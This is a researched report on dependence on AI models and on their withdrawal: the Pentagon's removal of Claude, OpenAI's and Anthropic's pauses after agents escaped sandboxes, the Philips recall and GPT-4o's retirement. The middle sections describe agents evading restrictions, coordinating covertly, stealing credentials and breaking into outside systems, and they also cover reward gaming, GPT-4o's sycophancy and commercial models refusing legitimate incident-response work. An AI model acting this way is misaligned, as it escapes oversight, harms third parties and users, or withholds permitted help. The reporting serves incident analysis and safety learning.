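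Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS a few days after the BBC's report that the change had not hampered operations. But Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar's company is paid to keep Maven running. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, though the substitutes may have improved since then. Measurements of how long analysts took before and after the change, and how often they had to correct the model, would be better evidence than these opinions.

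On the unclassified side, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added because of the dispute. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features more than the models. Users of GenAI.mil could not build agents or connect the platform to their email.

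### Why some removals took hours and others months

| | What Claude was part of | Substitute available when the order came? | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | A chat and coding tool for all staff | Yes, ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini | Hours |
| Nuclear security agency | Research and other work it funded | Teams had to pause the work | Days |
| Maven | Software for intelligence and targeting | None in use on classified networks | About two to five months, going by officials' statements |
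| The Pentagon as a whole | Maven and other classified systems | None in use on classified networks | About seven months |

How hard Claude was to remove depended little on how many people used it. The health department had offered Claude to its entire staff but could remove it in an evening, because it was a separate tool and two others did roughly the same job. The Pentagon used Claude in tightly controlled parts of its network, but it had connected Claude to other software and had no approved replacement, so it was more dependent on Claude by the definition used here.

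The removal times in the table are only a rough measure of difficulty. The Pentagon was allowed six months, and some of its staff used that time to wait for a settlement. The health department moved faster than it needed to and lost work as a result. Its staff would have been better off if it had taken two weeks to export files and find out who was using Claude for what, even though the table would then show a longer removal.

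In September Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon has since approved models from several companies. That should shorten the next removal, because a substitute will already have passed security review. Teams will still have to move their prompts and agents, unless they already run some of their daily work on the substitute.

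## OpenAI and Anthropic pause their own models after misaligned behavior

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped using some of their own AI models because the models had done things nobody had authorized. The two companies are suppliers, but in these cases they were also the users who found the fault. The companies' own researchers and some outside testers lost access, while customers kept their service.

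The fault was misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers or users did not intend. To finish tasks that researchers had set them, the models got around restrictions and in some cases broke into other organizations' computers.

| What stopped | For how long | Position at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employees' use of a long-running model | Unpublished | Limited access again |
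| OpenAI's ExploitGym security test | From July 19 | Still off |
| OpenAI's research prototype | From late July | In quarantine |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | Two weeks | Partly running, largest run on hold |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From July 23, only briefly for in-house tests | Running |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks | Mostly running |

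### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that led the company to pause the model. In one, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Although it had instructions to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, it spent an hour getting around the restrictions on its test computer and then published the results on GitHub, a public website for code, following the contest's rules. In the other, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security check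 that had blocked its first attempt. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited its method. This did no harm, but it shows that pausing a model cannot retract what the model has already sent out.

OpenAI has not published how many employees lost the model or for how long. It restored limited access several weeks before July 20, on new conditions. The company had built tests from the failures, trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole series of actions rather than each one separately. If the model appears to be crossing a limit, the monitor pauses the session and the user decides whether to continue.

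Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. One missed action was a command to stop every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. OpenAI could judge it minor partly by luck, because the command timed out.

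The safeguards also covered only one kind of use. OpenAI was testing other models' hacking skills during the same weeks, and it later said it had left the safeguards off in those tests to see what the models could do without them (OpenAI, 2026).

### A restart before anyone understood the cause

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July, and a research prototype it never meant to release. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access.

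The warning signs began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and found ways onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's incident report. On July 4 the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed.

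Responders then took the store offline, discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, and rebuilt it without the weakness they had found. Security tests resumed on July 7, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again by a different route. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

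OpenAI had repaired the store but had not dealt with the agents' reason for misusing it. The company later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on a task that may have been impossible kept trying other approaches, which their training had sometimes rewarded. Closing one route around a restriction leaves an agent with the same reason to find another, a problem AWS did not face when it repaired its database in October 2025.

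The decision to restart looks worse now than it would have on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. But others in the company had seen it, some of them six weeks earlier. Whoever approved the restart could have asked other teams whether they had noticed anything odd about these models, which would have taken much less time than the investigation that followed.

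### Shutting down the prototype

OpenAI's security software raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of the company's stored passwords and keys and took administrator control of one of its computing clusters. The next day, OpenAI connected this activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had announced on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.

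OpenAI took ten days to turn everything off. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models was shut down, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. By July 28 it had encrypted the prototype and removed researchers' access to it, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. Research teams save many versions of a model as they train it, so some can be running in places that nobody has listed.

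OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider pause, in which the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon opened a restricted route for running code and then reviewed each job separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26.

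The break-in was only one reason for this. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing, might have critical hacking abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's own policy committed it to pausing development at that point. (OpenAI's later decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra took nothing away from anyone, since that model had no users.)

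### Anthropic's pauses

After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own tests. It began on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It identified the three incidents the next day. OpenAI's staff had let a test continue on June 27 despite having stronger evidence.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations while looking for a fictional target. Researchers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognizing that the systems were real. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded in its written reasoning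 that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

On July 30 Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a misaligned model. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in one of its tests, which deliberately included internet access. By August 31 Anthropic had changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames poor operational security, but it also faults the models for reasoning toward a convenient conclusion and being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. If Anthropic had fixed the open connection in July and resumed at once, it would have acted only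 on the first explanation.

Anthropic kept outside testers from running cybersecurity tests on unreleased models, and it paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*) that some of these pauses gave it time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. The company had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. By the end of August the tests and most of the training had resumed, though some tasks were still waiting for human review and others for a better monitor.

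### Deciding when to resume

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. The safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Under this rule, the staff would have had to justify continuing the test on June 27 rather than justify stopping it. If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, the deadline would have been 12:33, about five hours before responders acted and two hours before the agents read the stored passwords.

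OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is less persuasive because the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have been useless if staff had responded to it as they did in June.

The 30-minute rule still relies on people to recognize false alarms. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. An engineer who has cleared 20 false alarms in a month may be too quick to dismiss a real one.

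Tests before a restart can miss rare behavior. Anthropic found problems in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, the company would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. OpenAI's replay of known failures could show whether a fix worked on those failures but could hardly rule out others. So it makes sense that both companies restarted with monitors that can interrupt a run. Anthropic's monitor blocks attempts to escape the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person.

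Anthropic also asked its outside testers to check that the sandbox is closed before every test, to tell the model plainly what it must not touch, and to confirm that each task is possible. The last step addresses the problem behind most of the messages on OpenAI's message board.

A fixed period is a poor condition for ending a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Similarly, OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and the company wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting it. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot judge whether it restarts too soon. The company has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its return.

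The claims desk would face a smaller version of this decision after turning off the model that marked flood-damaged cars as repairable. It could correct the flood instructions, rerun the flood claims and turn the model back on the same afternoon. But if the model got floods wrong because it was not using the photographs at all, hail and fire claims would be wrong too, and rerunning only the flood claims would not reveal those errors.

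### What the pauses cost and what kept running

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The monitoring is a continuing expense, equal to roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. A developer that spends $10 million a month running those models would spend another $2 million a month on monitoring, which would exceed the $15 million estimate within eight months.

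Stopping early can be much less disruptive. In February Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during training. The company went back to a copy from before the behavior appeared, changed the training tasks and continued from there, losing three days of training. In April it had to freeze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it found problems in over 10% of them. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

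Developers use cybersecurity tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs, so pausing the tests also leaves them knowing less about models they are still building. OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure computers first.

Both companies kept their main products running, including models that had taken part in the incidents. OpenAI quarantined the prototype, which had no customers. It kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the market, even though agents using it had copied private test data from Hugging Face and published it. OpenAI had a fair argument for treating the two models differently. Customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions and surrounding software that were absent from the test, and in a later experiment these made a model's attacks on computer systems more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI ran that experiment itself, and its incident report calls the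 results preliminary.

The same argument is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic's partners use it without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. By August 31, Anthropic had given its testers a list of precautions but was still developing a matching one for those partners.

### How far the developers rely on their own models

Neither company had to manage without a model that its staff depend on. OpenAI's first pause came closest because employees were using the model for real work, but it was in limited use, so few of them had probably built much around it. Anthropic stopped tests and training tasks, but it kept running the agents its staff use every day and expanded its monitoring of them.

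Losing those agents would be a much bigger problem. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (LeMagIT, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, a figure the company disclosed when it filed to go public in October. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of its model research and development that month, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a short instruction, with people supervising.

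These figures measure use, but dependence is also affected by what alternatives are available. Suppose Claude writes 90 of every 100 code changes and the engineers write ten. If the engineers could write 30 once they no longer had to direct and check Claude, the company would lose 70% of its output, measured in code changes. It would lose far less if only the newest model were unsafe and an older Claude could take over. If every Claude model had the fault, the closest substitute would belong to a competitor, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to let that competitor's model read its code.

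Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If so, a long pause would threaten the business plan as well as current work, which could make managers slower to order one.

OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on AI models to monitor other AI models, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If engineers turned off a whole family of models because of a shared fault, they could disable the monitors along with the agents. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November 2025, when a failure of its own products locked some of its engineers out of their repair tools.

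### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face needed AI to defend itself. The language model it already used to pick out serious security warnings helped it detect the intrusion. The company then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. AI agents could read the log in hours rather than the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

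The staff first tried models from commercial suppliers. The log was full of real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

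Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems, so no supplier's filter could block the staff's requests, and the stolen passwords in the log never left those systems. The company needed a capable model that it could run itself, and gave no sign of wanting a Chinese one in particular. An organization whose rules forbid Chinese models would have had to find another such model.

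Claude remained available throughout, but for this one task the effect was much the same as an outage or a withdrawal. A refusal is also harder for software to detect, because it can arrive promptly as ordinary text, and a gateway that checks only for errors and slow replies would count it as a success.

The usual fallbacks might not have helped. Opus, which normally handles blocked Fable 5 requests, also refused much of this work, and a second commercial supplier may have similar filters. Similar policies can therefore cause a common-mode failure, in which two suppliers that share no equipment refuse the same request at the same time.

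A supplier can make exceptions for customers it trusts, as OpenAI did when it added Hugging Face to a program for such customers after the attack. An exception is worth arranging in advance, but the supplier can end it. Mythos 5 was also open only to selected defenders, who lost access overnight in June.

Hugging Face advises other organizations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It could switch to one during an attack because, as an AI company, it had the computers and staff to run a large model. An insurer would have to buy or rent the hardware and train someone to use it. To find out whether it needs to, the insurer could first run last year's fraud files and security logs through its usual model and count the refusals.

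## Recalls of products that users depend on: Philips breathing machines and GPT-4o

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused their own models in the summer of 2026, customers kept their service. A supplier that finds a fault in a product people depend on has a harder decision, because withdrawing it can also hurt them.

Philips, a Dutch maker of medical equipment, faced that decision in 2021 over machines that help people breathe. Its recall had nothing to do with AI, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained publicly how it weighed the danger of using the machines against the danger of stopping. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, a model that some people relied on for emotional support as well as for work. ("Recall" is a legal term for medical devices, while OpenAI's decisions were recalls only in the everyday sense.)

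### Foam in the breathing machines

The recall covered CPAP machines, BiPAP machines and ventilators. A CPAP machine, prescribed for obstructive sleep apnea, blows a steady stream of air through a mask to keep the airway open during sleep. A BiPAP machine blows air at higher pressure when the patient breathes in than when they breathe out. A ventilator controls or assists breathing, and some patients cannot live without one.

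Philips had put polyurethane foam in all three to reduce noise and vibration. According to the FDA, the foam could break down, and patients might then inhale or swallow black particles or breathe in chemicals. Heat, humidity and ozone cleaners could make this worse. The possible effects ranged from headaches and asthma to cancer.

Philips told the FDA in April 2021 that it planned to act, and announced the recall on June 14. In July the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The agency later put the number of machines at 15 million worldwide, although MedTech Dive had reported over 5 million in March 2022.

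The machines still ran after the announcement, so each patient had to decide whether to use one that night. The FDA's *Certain Philips Respironics Ventilators, BiPAP, and CPAP Machines Recalled* (2021) listed options for sleep-apnea patients to discuss with a doctor. They could stop using the machine, switch to one outside the recall, or try another treatment, such as a mouth guard or a different sleeping position. They could also keep using the recalled machine if the doctor thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

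The FDA told people who used the ventilators at home not to stop or change their treatment until they had spoken to a doctor. Other ventilators might be very scarce, and for someone who needed one to stay alive, continuing to use the recalled machine could be safer. These patients could ask about adding a filter to catch particles of foam, but a filter would not stop chemicals from the foam and could restrict the flow of air.

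Some patients may have been tempted to fix the machines themselves. In its *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, the FDA advised CPAP and BiPAP users not to add filters or remove the foam, since removing it could damage the machine or send more particles into the air tube.

### Weighing the harm of use against the harm of stopping

The doctor has to compare how often patients come to harm with the machine and without it, given whatever alternative they can get. Suppose, for illustration, that the foam makes one user in 10,000 seriously ill each year, and that going without treatment makes 20 in 10,000 seriously ill. US owners had registered about 2.6 million machines by March 2022. At those rates, 260 of them would become seriously ill in a year if they all kept using the machines, compared with 5,200 if they all stopped.

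If instead every patient can get a safe replacement, giving up the old machine does them almost no harm, and there is no reason to accept the 260 illnesses. The right advice changes because replacements are available, even though the foam is just as dangerous.

In 2021 the FDA did not know either real rate. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips had filed 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none involving an injury or death. According to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines*, the agency had received more than 116,000 further reports by September 2023, including 561 of deaths. It warned that such reports usually cannot show what caused an injury or how common it is. Publicity must explain much of the increase, because more than 21,000 of the reports arrived in the first 13 months, and the foam in machines up to 12 years old did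 not suddenly decay in spring 2021.

Better evidence came from a study of cancer rates among about 6,900 sleep-apnea patients, 1,200 of whom used Philips machines. Philips (2022), which had no part in the study, reported that users of its machines had no higher risk of cancer than patients who used other brands or had no treatment. This is evidence against a large increase in cancer, but 1,200 people are too few to rule out a small one. The study also covered only 2012 to 2020, and some cancers take longer than that to appear.

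Philips concluded from its own tests that the sleep machines were unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The FDA responded that the tests were not adequate to evaluate the risk fully (Shuren, 2023, *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall*). In May 2026, Philips Respironics (2026), the subsidiary that makes the machines, said it had completed the extra tests the FDA wanted and that they confirmed its conclusion. Tests on the ventilators were still going on.

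If Philips is right that the foam posed very little risk, sleep-apnea patients who stopped treatment in 2021 gave up a useful therapy to avoid that risk, though they couldn't have known this at the time. Ventilator patients faced the same uncertainty about the foam, but the risks were easier to compare because stopping would be fatal for some of them.

Patients who stopped using their machines on a doctor's advice could also have lost Medicare coverage for the treatment. Medicare continued to cover a machine only if the patient met a 90-day rule on using it. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) coordinated a letter asking the federal agency that runs Medicare to suspend the rule, because many patients would be unable to meet it before Philips repaired or replaced their machines.

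### Why the repairs took years

On September 1, 2021, Philips said it intended to repair or replace its main line of sleep machines within about 12 months. By the following March, it had shipped 650,000 replacements in the United States, a quarter of the number registered, and was still aiming to finish by the end of 2022. If nearly all of those replacements went out after September, Philips was shipping about 108,000 a month. At that rate, the other 1.95 million would have taken until September 2023.

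Few patients could easily buy another brand. From September 10, 2021, the FDA's shortage list included every category of CPAP and BiPAP machine. The agency worked with other manufacturers to increase supply but did not remove those categories until July 2023, 22 months later.

There were too few machines to go around, and the FDA relayed doctors' and patients' concerns that a first-come, first-served system would not account for how dangerous it was for each patient to wait. Philips set up an online form where patients could give information about their health and ask for priority. Anyone who did not fill it in waited in order of registration date.

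Philips also had trouble finding the patients, many of whom had received their machines from medical equipment suppliers. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA found 28 suppliers that did not know about the recall. Nine months after the announcement, about one in five Philips CPAP users in the company's surveys had not heard of it. On March 10, 2022, the FDA called the company's efforts inadequate and ordered it to notify all users, suppliers and health care providers.

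Some repairs caused new problems. In certain ventilators, the replacement foam could come loose and block the air inlet, and others still contained traces of the old foam. Philips gave some repaired sleep machines incorrect or duplicate serial numbers, so they could run on the wrong prescription or deliver no treatment. A similar machine with the new foam, sold abroad, failed a test for chemicals. The FDA asked for independent tests but advised patients to keep using their repaired machines in the meantime, so patients had to weigh the same two risks again.

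In April 2024 a federal court approved an agreement that restricts Philips's production and sale of new machines until it meets certain conditions. In May 2026, almost five years after the recall began, the company had not finished repairing or replacing the ventilators, which were the machines patients were least able to give up. A doctor who told a patient in 2021 to keep using a machine until it was repaired may have expected one year of exposure rather than five, so advice like this should include a date for reconsidering it.

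### The rollback of April 2025

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI changed its personality and abilities several times while keeping the name. One of these updates reached all users on April 25, 2025. It made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people to please them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

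OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well. For this GPT-4o update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had limited flattery.

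The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal this fault, because sycophancy can make a model more likable.

By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

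The rollback drew little resistance. Users had had the new version for only a few days, hardly long enough to build anything around it, and they got back a model they had used the week before. In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because its monitoring had found an increase in flagged content, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

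GPT-4o was still sycophantic after the rollback, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek outlet To Vima. OpenAI had easily removed the sycophancy that was four days old, but the rest was in a model that people had been getting used to for months.

### GPT-4o's removal and return in August 2025

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that consumers got no transition period. The old models disappeared from each account as soon as GPT-5 reached it, and existing conversations continued with the nearest new model. Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API.

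Many users objected immediately. Willison quoted a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play, and who found GPT-5 different enough to affect that work. Some of the anger may have been about a temporary fault. The program that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each message broke on launch day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that this made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

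Altman promised on August 8 to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. A few days later, it was in the menu by default for all paying users, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

The removal of GPT-4o was a product change. OpenAI wanted to spare people from choosing among models with confusing names, and many users had stayed with GPT-4o only because it was the default. The week before, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it did not give this as a reason for the removal. It retired seven other models at the same time, left GPT-4o available to developers and restored it within days, none of which suggests an urgent safety decision.

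OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and GPT-4o had been the default for most of them, so for most people the removal was permanent. Philips, by contrast, responded to FDA pressure by letting patients request priority on medical grounds.

### Retirement in 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had warmer personalities and more settings for adjusting them.

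That 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted the model. According to To Vima, it could still represent hundreds of thousands of people, and only users paying at least $20 a month could choose GPT-4o, which they had to select from a submenu for each new chat. If 5% of ChatGPT users could choose it, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could.

The amount of notice depended on how people used GPT-4o.

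| Users | Access ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, when GPT-5 arrived | August 7, 2025 | None |
| Paying ChatGPT users | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, in custom GPTs | April 3, 2026 | About nine weeks |
| Developers using the chat version through the API | February 16, 2026 | About three months |
| Developers using the 2024 versions through the API | January 14, 2027 (planned) | Three months |

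A custom GPT is an assistant that a customer builds inside ChatGPT with its own instructions and files. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that custom GPTs would move automatically to the closest newer model. This keeps them running, but the customer may not have checked the results.

Suppose the insurer's claims desk had built a custom GPT for drafting letters and needed 30 working days to test a replacement. It would have had enough time, with 46 working days between the announcement and April 3. If its handlers had used GPT-4o in ordinary chats instead, they would have had only 11 working days, too few to finish the test.

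According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, developers who used the chat version of GPT-4o learned in November 2025 that it would be retired, more than two months before ChatGPT users learned they would lose the model. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave developers who used the 2024 versions three months' notice. Its current policy promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. A safety problem specific to GPT-4o probably does not explain the shorter notice, because GPT-4.1 also got three months.

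Unlike the August removal, the 2026 retirement seems to have had a safety motive. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. The FDA had told patients what was wrong with their breathing machines, which gave them a reason to accept a worse treatment for a while. But the public announcement of GPT-4o's retirement mentioned only the model's low usage and improvements to newer models.

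More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, and the #keep4o campaign raised concerns about accessibility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models*. OpenAI retired the model anyway. It was in a stronger position than in August because most users had by then spent six months with other models. The August reversal had in effect turned a sudden withdrawal into an unplanned phase-out. The company later gave longer warnings for some models, including 90 days for o3.

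### How the two recalls compare

| | Philips machines | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Who could stop the product? | Each patient, on a doctor's advice | OpenAI, for everyone |
| Could the supplier reach users? | Often only through equipment suppliers | Yes, through their accounts |
| Was there a substitute? | Scarce until mid-2023 | Available at once, but some users disliked it |
| Did the recall hold? | It stayed in force, but patients could keep using the machines | Reversed for paying users in August 2025, upheld in 2026 |

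Philips could recall its breathing machines but could not make patients stop using them. The danger took longer to remove as a result, but patients who needed a ventilator to breathe could keep using theirs while they waited for a repair. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o from everyone at once, including people who would have been helped by a few more weeks of access. A supplier with that much control therefore has more reason to find out beforehand who depends on its product.

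OpenAI could also have warned people much more easily than Philips could. It could have shown a message to anyone who opened GPT-4o in July 2025, whereas Philips had to work through suppliers, public notices and an app. But to reach people who used GPT-4o inside another company's product, OpenAI would have had to go through that company.

### Were GPT-4o's users right to object?

GPT-4o users had a reasonable complaint in August 2025. OpenAI had removed something they paid for, without warning, and some of them used it for work. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had needed more time to switch. Casey Fiesler, a professor quoted by Willison, pointed out at the time that suddenly losing a source of support could also harm someone who relies on it. The FDA accepted the same kind of argument when it told some patients that stopping use of their breathing machines might be riskier than continuing.

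Some users described very large benefits. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and had since helped him manage chronic pain. A user's attachment to the model is not a good reason to dismiss accounts like this.

Yet the protests helped keep in use a model that was hurting other people. Altman said in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users, and subscribers could still use it for more than three months afterward. By February a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, argued that OpenAI should have acted sooner.

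Unlike the foam in the breathing machines, GPT-4o's flattery may have been part of the reason people wanted to keep the product. Sleep-apnea patients need the air, and the foam does nothing to increase that need. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who advises OpenAI on well-being, said that GPT-4o's sycophancy kept many people glued to it. A person whose delusion the model encourages may be among those most upset to lose it, so strong protest is poor evidence that a model is safe.

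The number of known cases is also poor evidence. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would account for many of the cases even if it were no worse than other models. Petitions from people it helped and lawsuits from people it harmed don't show how common either experience was.

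On balance, the users who objected in August did not obstruct a safety decision, because OpenAI had not made one. Their objection became weaker once Altman acknowledged the harm. Even then, OpenAI had other options besides leaving the model alone or removing it. From October 2025 it sent messages from users in acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if they had selected an older model like GPT-4o. This let a novelist keep drafting with GPT-4o, while someone in a crisis would get a model that OpenAI had trained for that situation.

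Some users opposed this as well, fearing that the new safeguards would take away the chatbot they liked. Estrella's story is their best argument, since he credits GPT-4o with helping him in the kind of conversation that OpenAI began to redirect. But OpenAI had worked with mental health experts on the replacement. To judge between the models, researchers would need to compare how similar people in distress fared after talking to each one, much as the cancer study compared sleep-apnea patients who used different brands of machine.

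## Whether people can still do the work without AI

For many tasks, the last fallback is for people to do the work themselves. Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data in Excel when they lost Claude, and the insurer's claims handlers would go back to reading garage reports and writing letters. This works only if the staff can still do the job without AI.

People may struggle to do the work without AI for three reasons. The sudden loss of a tool disrupts work they had planned around it. Months of relying on the tool may also have weakened their skills, an effect researchers call deskilling. And staff who joined after the tool arrived may never have learned the task. The disruption should ease as people adjust, but staff whose skills have weakened need practice, and those who never learned the task need training. An organization therefore has to know which of these problems it has.

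### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which leaves the hardest parts to a person. That person must also take over when the automation fails, often because of unusual conditions that require more skill than normal. But someone who mostly watches a machine gets little practice at running the plant.

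Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Later operators would not have those skills. A very reliable system may need the most spending on training, because its operators rarely have to step in.
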